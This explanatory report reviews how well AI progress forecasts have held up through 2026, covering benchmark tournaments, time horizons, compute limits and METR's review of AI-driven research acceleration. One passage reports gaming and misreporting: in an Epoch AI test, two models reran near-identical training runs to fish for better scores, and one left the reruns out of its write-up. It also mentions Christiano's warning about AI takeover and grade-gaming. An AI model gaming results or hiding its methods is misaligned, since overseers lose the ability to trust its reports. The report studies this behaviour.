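The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were specialists in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events of all kinds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

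| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they still gave the Olympiad result less than a 10% chance. The four misses are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because a model that is better at mathematics will tend to do better on all four.

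Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered energy and weapons. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general, and both overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million.

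Individual participants failed to beat a formula that simply extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not beat the formula either. Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks, so a legislator can't settle the argument about whether AI might cause human extinction by finding out who forecast benchmarks best.

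Extending the trend also worked for AI's own skill at forecasting. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By July 2026 they probably had, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But professional forecasters were still slightly ahead in a tournament that Metaculus (2026) ran early in the year.

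### A panel that forecasts every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the larger group, known as LEAP, that the institute now surveys each month. In August and September 2025, the institute asked the panel about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which only one had been solved. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of them by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

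On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems then unsolved. Understanding AI reported that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day.

Events with a 10% chance do happen, so the experts' written reasons are a better test of their judgment than the number alone. Many who gave low probabilities argued, wrongly, that AI of the current kind could apply known techniques but could not develop the new concepts that such a problem needs. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Others pointed out that at least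 two years must pass between publication and a prize, so some of the low probabilities for 2027 reflected this waiting period more than doubts about AI's ability.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the date. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the result after peer review. The median prediction from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude's approach for part of the work, so the Riemann proof might not count even after a journal publishes it.

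In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

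METR's November results imply an 80% time horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours, two to three times what the median expert had forecast seven months earlier. The same experts gave models an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and models may have done so already.

### The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake about task length. In April 2025 they published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first year with what happened and gives each measure a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, although most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

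The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. The financial forecasts were closer. The forecasters expected OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than forecast.

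It is harder to say whether the time horizon grew on schedule. The 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

The typical run also gave an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, for the end of 2026. To reach that from 1.5 hours in April 2026, the horizon would have had to double about every 40 days. In November it was 7 to 10 hours, which put models more than a year behind the scenario even at METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

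The scenario was again too cautious about revenue. It predicted that the leading company would earn $55 billion a year by 2026. Wiblin (2026) reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* that Anthropic alone had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May. One of the graders wrote in a later comment on Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since February. The scenario therefore overestimated how capable AI would become and underestimated how much it would earn.

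### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 people in a survey about AI progress in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In mid-January 2026 she published forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. In early March, after METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, she guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

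Converting these figures into growth rates shows what she assumed. The longest time horizon she could start from was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025.

| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Place in Cotra's forecasts | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | January, 20th percentile | 8.1 months |
| 24 hours | January, median | 5.7 months |
| 40 hours | January, 80th percentile | 4.3 months |
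| 100 hours | March, lower end of her guess | 3.0 months |

A doubling time of 4.3 months is almost exactly METR's figure of 131 days for models released since 2023. So in January, Cotra gave only about a one-in-five chance that the horizon would grow faster than it had over the previous three years. The rate since 2024, one doubling every 89 days, was well outside her range.

An interval around a trend line covers random variation, but not the chance that the forecaster chose the wrong trend. Cotra recognized this and raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster than the long-run trend, which gave somewhat less than 20. But the top of her range was only 2.7 times the bottom, while the growth rates people were using at the time gave answers more than five times apart.

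The measurements were also imprecise. If Cotra's uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her range for a model that did not exist yet corresponds to a 95% interval of about 8 to 75 hours, a factor of roughly 10. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which it had already tested, was wider, spanning a factor of more than 12.

In March, Cotra concluded that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. She did not take METR's 12-hour estimate literally. She relied on the model's results on individual tasks and on reports of agents building programs that would take a person weeks, such as a C compiler.

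Cotra was right about that. But METR's November figure was about 40 hours, the 80th percentile of her January forecast and less than half of her March guess. METR had changed its tasks by November, so neither forecast can be scored exactly. If the horizon has kept doubling every 3.6 months since GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it will be close to 80 hours by the end of December. The January range, which she gave up after seven weeks, may turn out to have been only a little too low.

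Her revenue forecast is doing well too. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December 2026, with a range of $60 billion to $300 billion. In July, Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for more than $200 billion.

In January, Cotra also listed ten tasks and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August.

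| Field | Easier task (80%) | Verdict | Harder task (20%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival standard | Not done |
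| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities still look about right, since they implied that AI would manage four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. In August, it was unclear whether AI could write the mathematics paper, because some people doubted that it could explain its results well enough. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that Anthropic had posted a five-page paper in December, signed by Claude, that settled a decades-old question about linear operators.

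Cotra considered AI planning a wedding "very clearly far" from happening, though the task needs no new ideas, only months of dealing reliably with caterers and guests.

### Predictions of a wall

People who expected progress to stall did worse than any of these forecasters. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he tried newer ones and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin, who tells this story, had himself published an explanation of why experts had become more pessimistic just as those experts were changing their minds.

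Many sceptics in 2025 argued that AI would be unable to do significant jobs until it could keep learning after training or until developers made some other major change to how it worked. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on either of these. Agents improved anyway, because developers used more data and compute and the models made fewer mistakes at each step.

Some people treated GPT-5, released in August 2025, as proof that human-level AI was not close. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* (2025) argued that one model was weak evidence for that conclusion. GPT-5 had disappointed the public but was in line with the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Piper (2025) reviewed that year's predictions in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* and found that people who disliked AI tended to assume it was incompetent, and forecast badly as a result.

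Some sceptical forecasts can't be judged yet. The date in *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* is more than three years away. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) The forecast could still be right, even though the essay's description of progress as "pretty slow and incremental" now looks wrong.

Sceptics were right to doubt the boldest claims from AI companies. In 2023, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that something much like AGI could arrive in two to three years. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that in 2025 he was still giving the same estimate. Even Kokotajlo, who expects AGI soon, told Collier that Amodei had been too optimistic about the date.

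Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, said in 2025 that the "powerful AI" Amodei had described in an essay would be "buildable" by the end of 2026. This forecast is very hard to score. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, but in November the best public models still failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an ordinary employee. A company could also say that it was able to build such a system without having built it.

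At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have taken the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

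That revision went too far, at least on the time horizon. At 170 days per doubling, the horizon would have been about 12 hours when GPT-6 Astra was released, but METR measured about 40 hours. Models probably first reached an eight-hour horizon with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, six months later than in the fast scenario that Greenblatt had abandoned.

Greenblatt lowered his forecast after a few disappointing months, and Cotra raised hers after a few exciting ones. Both seem to have overreacted. Seven or eight months of results include only a handful of record-setting models, too few to show that the trend has changed.

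### Two benchmarks that started near zero

Some of the largest errors have come on benchmarks where models score close to zero. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A March forecast of 90% would be right or wrong depending on which setup counted.

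The Remote Labor Index, which is closer to ordinary work, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Just over a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, which was only two months older. Roughly half of the year's gain therefore came from the newest model.

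A score near zero does not show how close a model is to succeeding. This was also true of MATH in 2021. A commenter on Steinhardt's first review suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks had changed soon after their release, citing LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters who did this for ARC-AGI-3 would still have had trouble choosing a number for November, but they would have known to give a very wide range.

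### Do the errors lean one way?

The survey of 421 people is a good test of the common view that forecasters underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks and overestimate its real-world impact. It asked about both, and participants answered around the end of 2024, before they could know the results. Most were fairly new to AI work, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025. Starting scores include results for OpenAI's o3, which came out while the survey was open.

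| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
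| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions, depending on who made them and when. Benchmark forecasts were too low twice, too high once and nearly exact twice. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark. The big underestimates of 2021 and 2022 came mostly from generalists who expected slow progress, but by 2025 people answering such surveys expected fast progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions an older analysis of 64 Metaculus questions, which found weak signs that forecasters had expected AI to progress too quickly.

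The other half of the claim is wrong about revenue. Nearly everyone who forecast revenue guessed too low, including people who expected AI to transform the world within a decade. The survey's starting figure was a few months out of date, which explains some of the error, but revenue also grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, while many participants had expected it to double or triple. Participants also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high" in 2025, which it did.

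Forecasters overestimated the size and speed of effects that depended on institutions or large numbers of people changing their behaviour, such as political propaganda, public alarm and new chip factories. They underestimated revenue, perhaps because paying for a useful product is much easier. This explanation is tentative, since it rests on a few cases and patterns are easy to find after the results are in.

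People also remember the forecasts that came true. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls Kokotajlo's 2021 essay a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years, and OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it. Few people grade the 2021 scenarios that failed. If enough people make forecasts and only the accurate ones get attention, a lucky guesser will look skilled. Selective attention can also make a failed forecast famous, as it has with Amodei's among sceptics.

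Forecasters who grade all their old predictions give a better idea of what to expect. State of AI Report publishes about ten predictions for the coming year in each edition and grades them in the next. Of the 69 it had graded by 2026, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assessed eight major predictions from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. It rated three as on track, four as undecided and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong. The 2022 tournament is better protected against selective memory than any single essay because its organisers fixed all 172 questions in advance. Of those, 134 still have no answer, and the next group comes due in 2030.

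## How far can the trends be extended beyond 2026?

Training compute cannot grow fivefold a year forever, because each year of growth needs more chips, electricity and money than the last, and any of these could run short by 2030. But AI systems have begun to do part of the research that improves them, which could speed up progress even if compute grows more slowly. Most of the disagreement about the years after 2026 is over how large this speedup will be.

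### Power, data, time and money

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, makes the fullest case for extending the trends. It projects training runs of about 10^29 FLOP by 2030, nearly 5,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to complete one such run.

Compute could reach that figure even if it grew more slowly than in the past. If the largest run in September 2026 was still about the size of Grok 4's, compute would have to grow 200-fold by the end of 2030, or about 3.4-fold a year. The projection could therefore still be met despite the slowdown in the largest known runs since early 2025.

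The table adds a separate estimate by Epoch AI of how long training runs can get.

| Limit | Epoch AI's estimate | When it could start to slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Gigawatts for the largest runs by 2030 | Unlikely before 2028 |
| Public text written by people | Enough to keep scaling for now | 2027 or later |
| Length of training runs | Little reason to train for more than about 9 months | Around May 2027 |
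| Money | Over $100 billion for the largest training cluster of 2030 | If revenue stops growing at recent rates |

Supplying gigawatts to one site would be difficult, but developers can build solar farms with batteries, or gas plants that don't depend on the grid. They have also begun to spread training over several sites. Epoch AI is less sure about data and could not fully rule out a shortage, though developers can use AI to generate more, and the success of reasoning models makes this look more promising.

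The limit on training time comes from the cost of starting early. Since 2020, the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year. But a developer who starts a long run commits to the methods and chips of that date, while one who waits can use better ones. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. Waiting a year therefore makes each dollar spent on training about four times as useful (3 × 1.35 = 4.05). If a model has to be ready by a fixed date, a run that lasts *d* years gives

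effective compute = constant × d × 4.05^(−d)

The best length for a training run, *d*, is 1 / ln 4.05, or 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster. The formula also implies that faster research favours shorter runs. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best length would fall below six months.

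Epoch AI concluded that extending present trends is a strong baseline for forecasts to 2030. Extrapolation had worked well for a decade, and Epoch AI found most arguments for an early slowdown weak. Its forecasts of AI capabilities were too cautious, at least in mathematics. It expected AI to help mathematicians formalise their proof sketches by 2030, but by late 2026 AI was also finding new proofs.

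### The leading developers' share of the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) examined another limit, which is how far the leading developers can grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI's share was therefore rising each year, and Anthropic's probably was too. Together they used about 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025.

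If they start with 20% of the world's chips and keep growing fourfold a year while the world's supply triples, their share after *t* years is 20% × (4/3)^*t*. That share doubles in about two and a half years, passes 80% in the fifth year, and would have to exceed 100% in the sixth. Google, Meta and xAI also want more chips, so the room for growth would run out sooner.

From then on, the leading developers could grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI dramatically sped up economic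 growth.

Revenue has grown fast enough so far to keep investors interested. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI considers Anthropic's growth in that quarter almost certainly unsustainable, since at that rate revenue would grow about 80-fold in a year.

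Progress would continue after such a slowdown. Even with flat spending, companies would add to their stock of chips for years, and chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. But if training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, a thousandfold increase would take seven and a half years instead of a little over four. A training run of 10^29 FLOP by 2030 still looks possible, partly because the leading developers can take a larger share of the world's chips until then. It would be much harder for training compute to keep growing at the same rate through the 2030s.

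All of this concerns physical compute. In its 2030 report, Epoch AI saw no particular reason to expect progress in algorithms to accelerate, but by late 2026 there was evidence that it had.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on its training runs, and interviews with about 15 employees. The team did not test the unreleased models itself.

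Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the result for a wider set of companies.

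| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |

The main interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes mostly from different assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. An analyst who assumes larger differences in difficulty among the hardest tasks will find faster recent progress.

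Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Including the unreleased models makes a lasting change look more likely. But Anthropic's progress was fairly slow just before the speed-up, which may make the change look larger than it was.

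METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

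The team also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check this because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible because a list of what speeds up AI research would be useful to any rival. But this also means that companies have the most reason to withhold the most valuable evidence about the pace of AI progress.

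### Forecasting a superhuman AI researcher

Five days after METR published its findings, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say an AI company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now thought a company would probably reach this point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of happening before 2029.

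They first worked out how much of the acceleration came from AI. They used a factor of 1.7, which is about 80% of a doubling if the share applies on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

They then forecast the date in several ways.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
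|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Run the August model, keeping only results that match METR's finding | February 2027 (median) |

The last method uses a model that simulates many possible futures with different settings, such as how much research depends on compute. The forecasters kept the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 and looked at what happened next in those. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically sound and only its settings were off. But if the speed-up came from something the model leaves out, the few simulations they kept match it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what their model had got wrong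 but reached no firm conclusion.

The other methods are only partly independent of this one, since most of them rely on data or reports from Anthropic. They also depend heavily on METR's central estimate. If the pace is 1.3 times the earlier one, the lowest figure that would not have surprised METR, the same calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.2. That would have surprised few people. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

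The forecasters also estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario, while the length of tasks that models could complete was more than a year behind it. This may be because AI helps researchers a great deal before it can work alone for long, or because one of the two measures is wrong.

### Can AI do the research without people?

Epoch AI tested how well AI could do research on its own in October 2026, a month before METR published its findings. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose it because neither model had seen the paper describing it.

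GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. They had to come up with an idea, write the code, run experiments and try again until they succeeded or gave up. GPT-5.6 Sol's method made training much slower. After correcting for that and leaving out improvements that did not count, Epoch AI put its gain at 15% of the human method's. On a generous reading, the figure is 35%. Even the smaller gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

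Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both made their results look better than they were. When progress stalled, they repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would produce a better score. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training that happened to score well. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up. Anyone using such models for research would have to check all of their results, which would take up some of the time saved.

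Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, without mentioning its source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

This is one research problem, and human teams do not always produce a publishable method either. But *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a similar result from CRUX, a Princeton project in which AI agents attempted research questions. The original human authors judged the resulting papers and rejected them.

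These results are compatible with METR's because Epoch AI gave the whole project to the model, while METR mainly measured how much faster people work with AI's help. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR wrote that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers reported early signs that this might change soon. The forecasts for 2027 require AI to go from helping researchers to replacing them within about a year.

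### Why informed forecasts differ by more than a decade

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel instead expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

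Two weeks later, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. That is 13 years after the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher, but the two forecasts are for different events. A company could automate its AI research long before machines took over every other job.

Their forecasts are closer for similar events. The AI Futures forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's probability is much lower even though it covers an extra year, but it is still too high for a legislator to ignore.

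Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, was more worried than these dates suggest. Forbes Australia reported that he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The reruns in Epoch AI's test are a small example of this. Because "high risk" has no number attached, it will be hard to judge the warning's accuracy later unless a takeover happens.

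Much of the disagreement comes down to whether AI research is short of labour or of experiments. Most people at the leading developers already wrote their code entirely through AI by May 2026, according to Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*. But an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for chips. A common way to describe the trade-off is

research output = labour^a × (compute for experiments)^(1 − a)

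where *a* is the importance of labour, between 0 and 1. The table shows how much more research a company would get from extra labour with the same chips.

| Importance of labour (*a*) | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times | 126 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 8 times |

The values in the rows are fairly close for a tenfold increase, which may be roughly what AI provides now, but far apart for a thousandfold increase. Today's data are therefore consistent with very different futures.

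Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the middle row to work backwards from METR's finding to the increase in labour it would require. If physical compute and better methods each contribute half of the growth in effective compute, and physical compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. Cotra allows for methods improving 2 to 3 times as fast, which, with *a* at 0.5, requires the square of that factor in labour, or 4 to 9 times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

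The estimate of 10 is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported for their own work. But the staff's figure came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra also calls the estimate of 10 very uncertain, so the two may agree partly by luck.

Tom Davidson, a researcher on the economics of AI, separates when AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds strong support in METR's results for earlier automation and weaker support for continued acceleration. A doubling without more chips is evidence against economists who expected compute to become a bottleneck almost immediately, but compute could still become one later. Some methods may also work only in very large models, in which case a shortage of chips would slow the discovery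 of better algorithms.

People also disagree about whether skill on tasks that a computer can check will carry over to judgement. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and mathematics, which persuaded Patel, has answers that software can verify. It is much harder to grade a choice about which experiment is worth a month of computing time. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about research direction. That small share could still include the few large decisions that may determine most of what a research team achieves.

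The remaining disagreement is over how far to trust evidence from inside the companies. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said that a speed-up above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

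The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company has a lot of freedom to decide whether it has passed 2.

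Self-reports cannot replace the missing data. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Outsiders can test released models, as Epoch AI does, but not the stronger models that developers use internally. METR saw scores for the unreleased models, but acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

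## Has the 2023 warning about biological weapons been borne out?

Outsiders also rely on company tests to judge the most serious forecast of 2023, that AI could soon help many more people carry out a large biological attack. But governments and nonprofits have run tests too. The results of these independent tests depend heavily on whether participants answered questions or did the work in a laboratory.

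### What Amodei told the Senate

Some steps in making a biological weapon require expert knowledge that people can't get from Google or a textbook. Before the hearing, Anthropic spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether AI could supply it. Amodei wrote in his testimony that the models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated to the systems expected in two to three years and saw a substantial risk that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" unless suitable safeguards were adopted first.

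The warning combines a claim about capability (AI would supply every missing step), a claim about who could use it (many more people would have the technical means for a large attack) and a condition (developers had not put safeguards in place). Each needs different evidence. A model could supply every step and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Amodei made no prediction about models with good safeguards.

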